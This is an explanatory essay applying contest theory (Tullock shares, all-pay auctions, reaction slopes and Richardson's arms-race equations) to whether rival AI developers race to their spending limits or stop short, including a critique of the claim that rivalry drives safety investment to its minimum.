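# Competition over relative AI capability: when rivals race to the maximum and when they stop short of it

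## What it means for a race to go to the maximum

Companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI) gain partly according to how their systems compare with those of their rivals. A good chatbot may still lose most of its customers to a slightly better one. Economists and game theorists study such situations as contests, in which several players spend money or effort and the result for each depends on what all of them spend. They have applied the theory to lobbying, elections, research and war, and more recently to AI. A basic question in the theory is how far the players go, which for AI means whether competition for first place drives every developer as far as its money, chips and staff allow, or whether rivals settle at some lower level.

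In theory, rivals may race to the maximum or stop short of it, depending on how relative standing determines their reward, even though the word "race" suggests going flat out. A very small example can produce both outcomes.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, say the profit from a market that only these two serve. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to spend 10, 25 or 45 on its AI system. Each unit of spending buys one unit of capability, meaning what the system can do. Neither developer can raise more than 45, and neither gets its money back.

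Under one possible rule, each developer's share of the prize is proportional to its spending. If the prize is worth 100, a developer that spends 25 against a rival's 10 gets 25/35 of it, about 71, and keeps about 46 after its costs. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of models of competitive spending, Paarporn and Marden (2026) consider this rule a good fit for markets, where a somewhat weaker product still finds some buyers. The same numbers describe a lottery in which spending buys chances of winning the whole prize, if the developers care only about their average result.

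What a developer keeps when the two share the prize in proportion to spending:

| Own spending | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 25 | Rival spends 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 46.4 | 25 | 10.7 |
| 45 | 36.8 | 19.3 | 5 |

Under another rule the higher spender takes everything, and developers that tie split the prize.

What a developer keeps when the higher spender takes everything:

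| Own spending | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 25 | Rival spends 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | −25 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

In each column, the row with the highest number is a developer's best response, the choice that serves it best given what its rival does. The developers end up at a pair of choices in which each is the best response to the other.

With proportional shares, spending 25 is the best response in every column, so both developers spend 25 and keep 25. When the higher spender takes everything, the best response to 10 is 25, the best response to 25 is 45, and the best response to 45 is 45. Neither developer can then gain by changing its spending only when both spend 45, which leaves each with 5.

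A set of choices is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, when each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) calls such a set "self-countering", meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good result for the players. In both tables, the developers would keep 40 each if both spent 10. But a developer that expects its rival to stay at 10 does better by moving to 25, which leaves it with 46.4 under proportional shares and 75 when the winner takes all.

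Restraint fails in both games, but they end at different levels because the last step brings in different amounts. Against a rival at 25, a developer that goes from 10 to 25 spends 15 more and, with proportional shares, brings in 21.4 more. Going from 25 to 45 costs 20 more and brings in only 14.3, so the developer stops at 25. An equilibrium in which players stop below the highest level open to them, because going further would cost more than it brings in, is called an interior equilibrium. When the winner takes all, the step from 25 to 45 still costs 20 but brings in 50. Both developers take it, and the result is a race to the maximum, an equilibrium in which every player goes to the highest level or speed open to it. Economists also call this a corner equilibrium, because the choice sits at the edge of what is possible.

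In the proportional game, 25 is the best response to every choice only because the developers have three options. If they could spend any amount, the best response to 10 would be about 21.6 and the best response to 45 about 22.1. The best response to 25 would still be 25, so both developers spending 25 would remain an equilibrium.

The height of the ceiling matters as much as the rule does. With proportional shares and a ceiling of 20, both developers would spend 20 and stop only because they had run out of money. When the winner takes all, a higher ceiling can end the race to the maximum. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists who both pay, but only the higher spender gets what he paid for. If the law caps spending at less than half of what the prize is worth to the less eager lobbyist, both spend exactly the cap. For example, if both value the prize at 100 and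 the ceiling is 45, both spend 45. If the ceiling were 60 and both spent 60, each would get 50 on average and lose 10, so one of them would rather spend nothing, and then the other could win with far less than 60. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so the players have to randomise. Under Che and Gale's formulas, each would spend 60 four times out of five and some amount between 0 and 20 the rest of the time.

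Che and Gale also show that capping what each rival can spend can intensify a race instead of calming it. Suppose one lobbyist values the prize at 100 and the other at 50. With no cap, they spend 37.5 between them on average, because the first can always outbid the second, who often gives up. Under a cap of 24, the first can no longer do this, so both spend 24, or 48 in total. Che and Gale suggest that limits on individual research budgets could likewise raise total research spending and bring an innovation sooner.

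### Absolute and positional value

In the proportional game, a capability of 25 brings in 71 against a rival at 10, 50 against a rival at 25, and 36 against a rival at 45. The system is the same each time, but its positional value changes. Positional value is the part of a capability's worth that comes from being ahead of rivals, or from not being behind them. Absolute value is the part that doesn't depend on what rivals have. For example, a system that finds faults in its owner's software saves the owner the same hours of work however good other people's systems are.

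The idea of a positional good goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch. In *Social Limits to Growth*, he defined the positional economy as whatever is scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense or suffers from crowding as more people use it (*Note Biografiche* reproduces the passage). In a race between developers, value is positional because it depends on rank, rather than on scarcity or crowding as in Hirsch's definition.

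Most things that people compete over have value of both kinds. A degree, for example, may make its holder more productive, and it also puts the holder ahead of other applicants for the same job. AI models are probably similar, though some theorists attribute nearly all of their value to rank. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, treat the economic value of a model as "relative rather than absolute". They argue that customers respond to how a model compares with the others on offer, so one firm's investment lowers the value of what its rivals have already built, and even the market leader loses value if it stops investing. Their model assumes that value is relative, so it is not evidence for that claim, and it leaves out absolute value such as the hours that the fault-finding system saves.

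In the military case, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses the hope that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as able as people across most kinds of work, would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. The paper argues that no single step in capability may be enough for this, and that the advantage may depend on being sufficiently far ahead. If so, two states that reach the same level together gain no such advantage.

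A developer can reach its limit without positional rivalry, though. If each unit of capability cost 1 and earned 1.2 from uses that no rival could take away, a developer with no rivals would still spend its full 45.

### Three meanings of "race"

People who call AI development a race to the maximum may mean that every developer goes to the highest level available to it, that developers use up the whole value of the prize in competing for it, or that the level they reach keeps rising as the prize grows or the technology improves. These are separate claims, because small changes to the example can make any one of them true and the other two false.

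The first meaning of the maximum is the highest level of spending possible. If the higher spender takes everything, the ceiling stays at 45, and the prize doubles to 200, both developers still spend 45, because they cannot spend more and would win nothing with less. They are at the maximum, but they now keep 55 each, and their dissipation, the share of the prize that they together spend on competing for it, has fallen from 90% to 45%.

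Two developers can dissipate the whole prize, together spending as much as it is worth, without either reaching its spending ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 80 and shares follow the square of spending, so that a given lead counts for more than it does under proportional sharing. With a prize of 100, both developers spend 50 and get 50 back, so they keep nothing, though each could have spent 30 more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the general result that dissipation is complete once shares follow the square of spending or any higher power. In this example, spending rises with the prize until the prize reaches 160, when both developers hit the ceiling of 80. Beyond that, a larger prize only increases how much they keep.

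The level can keep rising even when there is no binding ceiling and spending doesn't use up the prize. Under proportional shares with no limit on spending, each developer spends 25 when the prize is 100, 50 when it is 200, and 100 when it is 400. The level rises as long as the prize does, and half the prize is left over each time. Better technology has a similar effect. If a unit of money comes to buy twice as much capability for both developers, their shares and spending stay the same, but both systems are twice as capable.

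The fraction of the prize spent stays at one half only if cost rises in proportion to effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes a contest where cost grows with the square of effort. Doubling the prize then doubles effort and quadruples cost, so the fraction spent doubles. The paper extends the calculation to cases where costs exceed the prize, but these are hard to accept as equilibria if players can spend nothing and lose nothing.

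The difference between a rising level and a race to the maximum is even clearer when players choose a speed instead of a level. In *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper on financial markets, traders choose how fast to grow their computing budgets, because profits depend on having more computing power than other traders. If being ahead is worth enough, they all settle on the same positive growth rate, an interior equilibrium in which nobody grows as fast as possible. Their budgets keep rising, but no trader gains on any other.

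The three claims therefore call for different evidence. A record of ever more capable AI systems is evidence about whether the level keeps rising, but developers could produce that record while stopping short of their limits at every date. Heavy losses are evidence about dissipation. To learn whether developers are at the maximum, one would have to know what they could have done but did not, such as using idle chips, raising more money, or releasing finished systems.

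An interior equilibrium can still be a bad one. The two developers who stop at 25 are each 15 worse off than if both stopped at 10. The traders in *Financial Epiplexity* spend effort to hold positions that never change, and they also wear out one another's trading signals faster. A planner acting for all of them would eliminate effort that serves only relative position, unless it also led to new discoveries. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI for cybersecurity, finds at most one interior equilibrium under its assumptions and describes the result as "a costly steady state". The waste is harder to judge for AI capability because users may gain from the better systems that rivalry produces, and the developers' payoffs don't include those gains. The payoffs also leave out harm to others. A developer stops at 25 because going further would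 not increase its own payoff, but a system at that level may already be able to do great damage to people who have no part in the contest.

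## When a rival's capability changes the value of one's own

In the proportional game described earlier, if a rival raises its spending from 10 to 45, a developer spending 25 loses more than three-quarters of its payoff, but its best choice is still 25. When the higher spender takes everything, a rival's increase from 10 to 25 raises the developer's best choice from 25 to 45.

A rival's progress can lower a developer's payoff, and it can also change how much the developer would gain from one more unit of capability. Only the second effect gives the developer a reason to choose a different level of capability. An argument that a developer must go faster because a rival's progress hurts it also needs to show that this progress raises the developer's gain from the next unit.

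### A rivalry that does not change the choice

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is mostly about the cost of checking what AI systems do, but a short passage treats the AI arms race between countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Each country values its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ, called the rivalry coefficient, measures how much a unit of the rival's capability hurts it.

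The formula includes no cost, so as it stands each country would want as much capability as it could get. To find out where the players would stop, suppose that a capability of x costs cx²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. If the rival has a capability of y, a player's payoff is

x − ψy − cx²/2.

One more unit of capability adds 1 to the player's payoff and subtracts about cx. The player stops where these are equal, at x = 1/c. The rivalry coefficient ψ doesn't affect this choice, because changing x doesn't change ψy. With c = 0.01, both players choose 100, whether ψ is 0.1 or 0.9.

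The level that maximizes the two players' combined payoff does depend on ψ. Each unit reduces the other player's payoff by ψ, so it is worth only 1 − ψ to the two together, and the best common level is (1 − ψ)/c. With ψ = 0.5, this level is 50.

A player's payoff when c = 0.01 and ψ = 0.5:

| Own capability | Rival has 50 | Rival has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 |

Going from 50 to 100 adds 12.5 in either column, so both players choose 100 and get a payoff of zero, when they could have had 12.5 each by choosing 50. Catalini and colleagues call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also an interior equilibrium, and the players would still choose 100 if neither cared about the other's capability. A stronger rivalry of this kind lowers payoffs without raising the capability the players choose. If ψ rose to 0.9, both would stay at 100, but each would get −40, and the best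 common level would fall to 10.

### Does rivalry drive safety to its floor?

Catalini and colleagues assume that work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Because ψ is positive, they argue, a country that pauses to improve safety loses relative security if its opponent keeps racing. They conclude that, in equilibrium, rivals reduce alignment to "the minimum viable floor".

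But a country that pauses gives up some of its own capability, which lowers its payoff even if ψ is zero. The payoff has no term for safety, so cutting safety doesn't lower it. A single developer with the same payoff and no rivals would also cut alignment to the minimum, so the conclusion comes from leaving safety out of the payoff and doesn't depend on rivalry.

Suppose instead that developers benefit from safety. Let each unit of safety cost one unit of capability, and let s units of safety be worth 2s − 0.01s² to the developer that provides them. The first unit is worth about 2 and the hundredth almost nothing. Under Catalini and colleagues' payoff, a developer adds safety until the next unit is worth 1, which happens at 50 units, again whatever ψ is. If ψ is 0.5, the best level for both developers together is 75. Rivals still provide less safety than is best for them jointly, which is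 part of the paper's claim, but they stay well above the floor.

Rivalry reduces safety if it makes a developer's own capability worth more. Suppose a developer values both its own capability, x, and its lead over a rival with capability y, so its payoff is x + ψ(x − y). A unit of its own capability is then worth 1 + ψ. With ψ = 0.5, the developer gives up 1.5 for each unit of safety and provides only 25 units. Once ψ reaches 1, it provides none. Setting ψ = 0.5 in the earlier example would raise the level of capability from 100 to 150.

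Multiplied out, the second formula is (1 + ψ)x − ψy, which differs from the first only in the extra ψ multiplying the developer's own capability. The claim that rivalry drives safety to its minimum holds only if the formula includes that extra ψ, or something like it, and ψ is large enough to outweigh the value of even the first unit of safety. Whether ψ is that large in AI depends on how much a developer gains from a lead.

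In another part of the paper, Catalini and colleagues reach a milder result without any rivalry term. Firms that deploy AI systems choose how much effort to put into checking them, at a rising cost, and bear a fraction of the harm when something goes wrong. They check less than would be best for society whenever that fraction is below one, but they stop checking entirely only in the limit where they bear none of the harm.

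### How far one side's progress moves the other

In a more general model, a developer's payoff is v(x − y) − C(x), where v is the value of its lead, x − y, and C is the cost of its capability, x. Suppose v is increasing but concave, so that each extra unit of lead adds less value than the one before, and each further unit of falling behind hurts more. The developer raises x until the next unit adds as much value as it costs, which happens when v′(x − y) = C′(x).

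If the rival now adds a unit, the developer's lead shrinks, and the next unit of lead becomes worth more. The developer adds capability in response. This restores part of the lead but also makes further units more expensive, so it stops before it has restored the whole. Differentiating the condition gives v″(dx − dy) = C″dx, and rearranging this gives

dx/dy = |v″| / (|v″| + C″).

This is the reaction slope, the amount of capability a developer adds for each unit its rival adds. The numerator measures how quickly the worth of a lead changes, and C″ how quickly the cost of another unit rises. If that cost rises at all, the slope is below one.

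For example, suppose a lead of d is worth d − 0.005d² for leads below 100, and the cost is the same as before with c = 0.01. Then |v″| and C″ are both 0.01, so the best response to a rival at y is 50 + y/2, which has a slope of one half. If the rival starts at zero, the developer goes to 50, the rival responds with 75, the developer with 87.5, and the rival with 93.75. The gap between successive levels halves each time, and both developers approach 100, where neither wants to move.

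This is the same level as in the ψ example, because one more unit is again worth 1 when the players are even. But here all the value is positional. At 100, each player has given up 50 without gaining a lead. If both had stayed at zero, they would also have been even and would have given up nothing.

The outcome is very different if every unit costs the same. Then C″ is zero and the slope is exactly one, so the developer matches its rival unit for unit to keep its preferred lead. If a unit costs 0.8, the preferred lead is 20, because the next unit of lead is then worth 0.8. Each developer wants only this modest lead, but they can't both be 20 ahead, so they race to the maximum. One goes to 20, the other to 40, the first to 60, and so on until they run out of money or chips.

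If a unit costs 1.2 instead, an even race is not worth extending. Each developer would rather trail by 20 than catch up at that cost, and both wind down to zero. With constant costs, a fairly small change in the unit cost determines whether developers race to the limit or don't race at all.

The cost of each additional unit of capability could also fall as capability grows, for instance if better AI systems made the next ones cheaper to build. C″ would then be negative, and the slope could exceed one. With C″ at −0.005 in the example, a developer would add two units of capability for each unit its rival adds. Diminishing returns on absolute value make the slope flatter. If the hours that a fault-finding system saves its owner grow more slowly as the system improves, this adds to the denominator, just as rising marginal costs do.

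Economists call choices strategic complements when a rival's increase makes one's own increase more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes when it makes one's own less worthwhile. Choices are complements when v is concave. They are substitutes when small leads are worth little and only a large one brings a decisive advantage, so that v gets steeper as the lead grows. A developer whose rival advances is then further from a decisive lead, so it chooses a lower capability. The ψ formula lies on the boundary between the two cases because its v is a straight line, which makes the slope of the best response zero. Both cases can occur in a single contest, as in the proportional game, where the best response first rises and then falls as the rival spends more.

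### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, modelled arms races with a similar pair of reactions. In his equations, a country builds up arms faster when the other country has more of them, and more slowly when its own stock is already a heavy burden. A constant term stands for grievances and ambitions that don't depend on the other side's weapons. With x and y as the two stocks of arms, the equations are

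dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The stocks settle if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the burdens outweigh the fears. The first country stops changing its stock when x = (k/a)y + g/a, so its reaction slope is k/a, and the other country's is l/b. Richardson's condition is therefore that the product of the two slopes is below one. A race can be stable even if one side overreacts. If one country adds 1.5 units for each unit its rival adds, and the rival adds 0.5 for each of the first country's, the product is 0.75 and the stocks settle.

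In the model of the lead, rising costs guarantee stability because both players' reaction lines have slopes below one. With constant costs, the product of the slopes is exactly one. If both players also want to be ahead, the lines are parallel and never meet, so the race has no equilibrium.

Richardson's countries do not weigh costs and benefits, and he described his equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. Deriving the slope from payoffs ties it to quantities one can at least try to estimate, such as how fast the cost of capability rises. But the derivation assumes that players take turns responding to the current level and never look ahead. The path it traces is therefore only an illustration, though the resting point does not depend on that assumption.

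### Status and positional externalities

The economist Robert Frank applies similar ideas to household spending. When a family buys a bigger house, its neighbours' houses seem smaller, and the family does not compensate them for that loss. Frank calls this a positional externality. He argues that people spend too much on things that others readily compare, such as houses, and too little on things whose value depends less on comparison, such as free time and safety at work. One of his remedies is a tax on consumption. In the ψ example, a charge of 0.5 on each unit of capability would lower each player's capability from 100 to 50, the best level for the two of them together.

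The externality in the ψ example makes 100 too high, but it isn't why anyone chooses 100. In Frank's account, spending also improves the spender's own standing, so concern for status raises spending. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model this as a game in which people value both what they consume and their rank in the consumption of one positional good. Buying more of that good moves a person up the ranking, so everyone spends more on it than they would if they didn't care about status. Richer people buy more than poorer people, and everyone ends up with the rank their income would have given them anyway.

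How much rivals waste depends on how they are spread out. Hopkins and Kornienko find that the poor are worse off in a more equal society, because when incomes are close together, a little extra spending moves a person past more others. They also find that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on the positional good, and people at any given income are worse off than in a poorer one.

The result about equality depends on people caring about rank. In a later paper, *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins has them compare amounts instead. If they are rivalrous, greater inequality can raise consumption at most income levels and lower welfare at all of them. The equivalent question for AI is whether customers choose the best system however small its lead, or pay according to how much better it is. If only rank matters, developers with nearly equal systems have the most to gain from another small improvement.

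For a long time, there was little evidence on these status models. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020), a paper on how inequality affects conspicuous spending, notes that theorists had studied the question but no experiment had directly shown that reducing inequality makes people save more and consume less.

### When being smarter stops paying

The value of reasoning about opponents clearly depends partly on how well one does it compared with them, so one might expect natural selection to produce ever deeper reasoners. Several theorists have tested this idea in models where types of player that earn more than average become more common, and nobody chooses a level of intelligence.

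*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl 1991, published as a journal article in 1993) starts with "dumb" players, who each stick to one move. It adds smart players at successive levels, each able to work out what everyone at lower levels will do. In a game where repeated reasoning leaves only one sensible move, the dumb players who happen to make that move survive alongside the smart ones, and the other dumb players die out. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". More generally, if there is a highest level of smart player, selection never eliminates all the dumb players.

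Stahl's players face the same game repeatedly, which favours a fixed habit that happens to be right. He concedes that smart players would probably do better if the game kept changing, though he thinks they would lose this advantage if the mechanical players could tell the games apart. He also leaves open whether ever smarter players might take over when there is no limit on how smart players can be and behaviour never settles.

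Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studies players facing unfamiliar games. Type 0 moves at random, type 1 plays the best response to type 0, and higher types respond to the mix of types below them. Whether a higher type does better depends on the game. In coordination games, where the aim is to match the other player, type 1 does as well as any higher type. In a hawk-dove game, each player wants to fight an opponent who yields and to yield to one who fights. Whichever move becomes common then does worse than the other, and no population made up of a single type is stable.

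Deeper reasoning helps most in games where each player wants to be one step ahead of the other. In the Travelers' Dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money up to, say, 200. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Each player therefore does best by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed. Mohlin finds that when players cannot tell how deeply their opponents reason, only types who think far enough ahead to reach that lowest claim survive. This arms race in reasoning continues until more depth no longer changes what a player does.

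The result changes if deeper reasoners can recognise shallower ones. In a version where the lowest claim is 2, a type 1 player claims 196 against a type 2 player, who sees this coming and claims 195. The type 2 player receives 197 and the type 1 player 193. Two players of the same type recognise each other, both claim 2, and receive 2 each. Because each type earns far more against the other than against its own, the population settles at about half of each if only these two types are left.

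Mohlin assumes that players of equal depth play the equilibrium when they meet. He admits that this might look arbitrary, but he reports similar results under two other assumptions. Most of his findings also hold in a simpler model in which each type responds only to the type directly below it. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin 2012), uses that simpler model and finds that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

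Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, find that limited reasoning can also flourish in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue for higher later gains. This happens only if players sometimes make reasoning mistakes and the later gains are tempting enough.

Mohlin's model leaves out the resources that intelligence uses, and counting them would help the lower types further. He points out that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Stahl does consider these resources. If each rung of his ladder takes more to maintain than the last, and the amount eventually exceeds the most that anyone can earn in the game, then players above some rung die out. An AI developer faces a less definite ceiling, because the prize may grow as systems improve and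 because capability is also useful where there is no opponent.

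## Competing for a fixed prize

Some prizes stay the same size however much rivals spend to win them. For example, a government contract may pay a set price, or the customers in a market may have a set budget. How much rivals spend on such a prize depends mainly on how much a lead in spending helps the leader. Economists describe this with a contest success function, the rule that turns spending into shares of a prize or chances of winning it. The more a given lead raises the leader's share, the more decisive the contest is.

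### Tullock's rule

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known rule in 1980, in work on people who spend money to win favours from politicians. If player i spends xᵢ, that player's share of the prize is

xᵢᵃ / S,

where S is the sum of every player's spending, each raised to the power a. The exponent a is the decisiveness of the contest. When a is 0, everyone gets the same share whatever they spend, and when a is 1, shares are proportional to spending. Suppose one of two players spends 10% more than the other. Its share is about 52% if a is 1, 55% if a is 2, 72% if a is 10, and almost 100% if a is 100. As a rises further, the rule approaches one in which the higher spender takes everything, so the two games in which developers spend 10, 25 or 45 belong to one family.

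*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, sets out assumptions that lead to this rule. They include that spending more always raises a player's share, that counting in dollars or cents makes no difference, and that when a player drops out, the others keep the same shares relative to one another. Corchón considers the last assumption debatable. It would probably fail in AI, where some products are closer substitutes than others. If a coding assistant left the market, its users would mostly move to other coding assistants, whose shares would then grow relative to those of other AI products.

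To find the equilibrium, suppose N players all value the prize at V and each unit of spending costs 1. Player i's payoff is Vxᵢᵃ/S − xᵢ. The player keeps spending until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

aVxᵢᵃ⁻¹(S − xᵢᵃ)/S² = 1.

If everyone spends the same amount x, then S is Nxᵃ, and the condition reduces to aV(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1. Each player therefore spends

x = aV(N − 1)/N²,

and together they spend aV(N − 1)/N. With a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each if a is 1 and 50 each if a is 2. Five players spend only 16 each if a is 1, because each is competing for a smaller share, but their total is 80 instead of 50.

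Dissipation, the fraction of the prize that the players together spend, is a(N − 1)/N. It reaches 100% when a equals N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five. Above that level the formula gives each player a negative payoff, so any of them would rather spend nothing. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives the same threshold for an equilibrium without randomising. The threshold applies when all N players take part. With five players and a at 1.5, each would spend 24 and lose 4 under the formula. But if three of them spend 33.3 each and the other two spend nothing, no one has a reason to change, because the three break even and either of the others would lose money by joining. A more decisive contest can reduce the number of rivals as well as raise what each one spends.

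With two players and a at 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each for half of a prize of 100. Neither player would accept that loss, but having one stay out isn't stable either. The other could then win by spending almost nothing, so the first would come back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise how much they spend. Their average total spending never exceeds the prize, because a player who spends nothing can't lose money. If players can choose any amount, the total equals the prize on average. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had run an experiment to test the prediction that players with a at 3 would together spend 150% of the prize, and they firmly rejected it. Baye and colleagues calculate that average total spending in equilibrium for that experiment was between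 97.5% and 100% of the prize.

A low enough ceiling on spending makes randomising unnecessary. Suppose the prize is 100 and neither of two developers can spend more than 45. When a is below 1.8, both spend the amount given by the formula, which is less than 45. When a is 1.8 or higher, both spend 45 and gain 5 each on average. In general, if the ceiling is less than half the prize, two equal rivals switch from stopping short of the ceiling to spending the maximum when a reaches four times the ceiling divided by the prize. A developer with little money therefore reaches its limit even in a contest where a small lead counts for little, while a rich one may stop short in a much more decisive contest.

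### Answering a heavy spender

For two players and a at 1, the condition for the best response simplifies to Vxⱼ/(xᵢ + xⱼ)² = 1, where xⱼ is the rival's spending. Player i's best response is therefore

xᵢ = √(Vxⱼ) − xⱼ.

With a prize of 100 and proportional shares:

| Rival spends | Best response | Payoff from best response | Payoff from matching the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 46 |
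| 9 | 21 | 49 | 41 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 | −14 |
| 81 | 9 | 1 | −31 |

A developer's best response rises until the rival spends 25, then falls, reaching zero when the rival spends 100. Against a light spender, the developer needs only a modest sum to take most of the prize. If the rival spends more, the contest becomes closer and extra spending is worth more. But against a heavy spender, total spending is so large that each extra unit adds little to the developer's share.

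Matching a heavy spender is therefore a mistake. If a rival doubles its spending from 25 to 50, the best response falls from 25 to about 21. Against a rival that spends 64, a developer loses 14 by matching it but makes a small profit by spending 16. These results assume that the developer cares only about its average payoff and that a small share is worth having.

### Unequal rivals

Rivals may differ in how much they value the prize or in how much they pay per unit of capability. Both differences affect their choice of capability in the same way, so a developer that pays half as much per unit chooses as much capability as one that values the prize twice as highly.

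Suppose shares are proportional and two developers value the prize at V₁ and V₂. Their conditions for the best response are V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Dividing one by the other shows that they spend in proportion to their valuations, which gives

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and x₂ = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)².

If one developer values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend 22.2 and 11.1. The weaker developer spends less than half of the 25 it would spend if it also valued the prize at 100. The stronger one also spends a little less than 25, because it faces less competition. Together they spend 33.3 instead of 50.

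The stronger developer gets 44.4 after its costs, and the weaker gets 5.6. If they agreed to spend nothing and split the prize evenly, they would get 50 and 25, so both would gain. But Corchón shows that the stronger developer prefers the contest to an even split if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does. An agreement between rivals this unequal would have to offer the stronger one more than half of the prize.

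A third developer may do best to stay out. When the first two are spending 33.3 between them, its first unit of spending would win it about 3% of the prize, which is worthwhile only if it values the whole prize at more than 33.3. Under proportional shares, any newcomer gains by entering only if it values the prize at more than the total that others already spend.

The rule itself can also favor one competitor. For example, customers' habits might make each unit an established company spends count three times as much as a unit its challenger spends. If the two companies value the prize equally and have the same costs, they still spend equal amounts. With a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, instead of the 25 it would spend without the bias, and the established company gets three-quarters of the prize. Corchón finds that equal spending by two such players is a general result for rules that depend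 only on the ratio of their efforts.

So far, each developer has chosen its spending without seeing the other's. If the stronger developer could commit first, with valuations of 100 and 50, it would spend 50, just enough to make it pointless for the weaker one to spend anything. If the weaker one could commit first, it would spend only 6.25. The stronger would respond with 18.75, and both would do better than if they had chosen at the same time. The stronger developer would keep 56.25, which is more than it would keep by moving first. In this range, the stronger developer's best response rises with its rival's spending, so the weaker one gains by starting low, provided it can't raise its spending afterwards.

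### When the higher spender takes everything

Economists call a contest an all-pay auction if the highest spender wins the whole prize and nobody gets their spending back. No fixed pair of choices is stable unless the ceiling on spending is low enough, and the ceiling of 60 in the earlier example was too high.

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out all the equilibria. If two rivals both value the prize at 100, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A developer that spends 30 against such a rival has a 30% chance of winning 100, so its expected winnings equal its spending. The same is true of every other amount up to 100, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. On average, each spends 50 and the two together spend 100, so neither expects any profit.

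Adding more equal rivals doesn't change average total spending, which is 100 in every equilibrium. With three rivals, all may randomise, spending 33.3 each on average, or one may stay out while the other two behave as before. There are infinitely many equilibria between these two.

Baye and colleagues note that the all-pay auction is the limit of many games in which players lack some information. Developers are unlikely to choose their budgets at random, but if each has private reasons for spending somewhat more or less, its rival faces much the same uncertainty as if the budget were random.

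The total is 100 only on average. With two equal rivals, it exceeds 100 half the time, so a single race in which the rivals together spent more than the prize was worth doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* mentions this variation as one explanation for spending above the prize's value, though people in experiments also often spend more than the equilibrium predicts.

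Inequality changes the outcome much more here than under proportional shares. Suppose again that the valuations are 100 and 50. The weaker developer will never spend more than 50, so the stronger one could guarantee a win by spending just over 50. In equilibrium, the stronger developer spends a random amount between 0 and 50, averaging 25. The weaker one spends nothing half the time and a random amount between 0 and 50 the rest of the time, for an average of 12.5. Total spending therefore averages 37.5. The stronger developer wins three times out of four. On average, it gains 50 after subtracting its spending, while the weaker one breaks even.

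Under this rule, the weaker developer must spend nothing half the time. Otherwise, the stronger would do better by always spending just over 50 than by randomising. Any third developer with a still lower valuation stays out. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses such differences to explain why only a few groups actively compete for political favours, and why they spend so little relative to the favours' value.

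Making a contest more decisive doesn't always increase total spending. When both rivals value the prize at 100, moving from proportional shares to the all-pay auction doubles total spending from 50 to 100. With valuations of 100 and 50, the same change raises it only from 33.3 to 37.5, and with valuations of 100 and 25, it lowers it from 20 to 15.6. The two rules produce the same total when the weaker rival values the prize at about 41% of what the stronger does. Below that point, the weaker rival gives up so often under the all-pay rule that the stronger can spend less than under proportional shares.

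These calculations assume that the rivals know each other's valuations. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) finds that this assumption is crucial, because when valuations are private, making one contestant stronger no longer always lowers total spending. AI developers know roughly how their rivals' released systems perform, but less about how much money their rivals expect to make from their next systems. An apparent leader may therefore have to spend more than it would if everyone agreed on how far ahead it was.

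### Why a spending cap can raise spending

Inequality also explains why a spending cap can raise total spending, as Che and Gale showed. Suppose one developer values the prize at 100, the other values it at 50, and neither may spend more than 20. The weaker developer can tie with the stronger one by spending 20, which gives it an even chance of a prize worth 50 to it, for an average profit of 5. Without the cap, its expected profit would be zero. Both developers therefore spend 20 every time.

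The cap lowers the stronger developer's average spending from 25 to 20 but raises the weaker one's from 12.5 to 20, so total spending rises from 37.5 to 40. The weaker developer also wins half the time instead of a quarter. If the valuations reflect how well each developer could use the prize, this is a loss on top of the extra spending.

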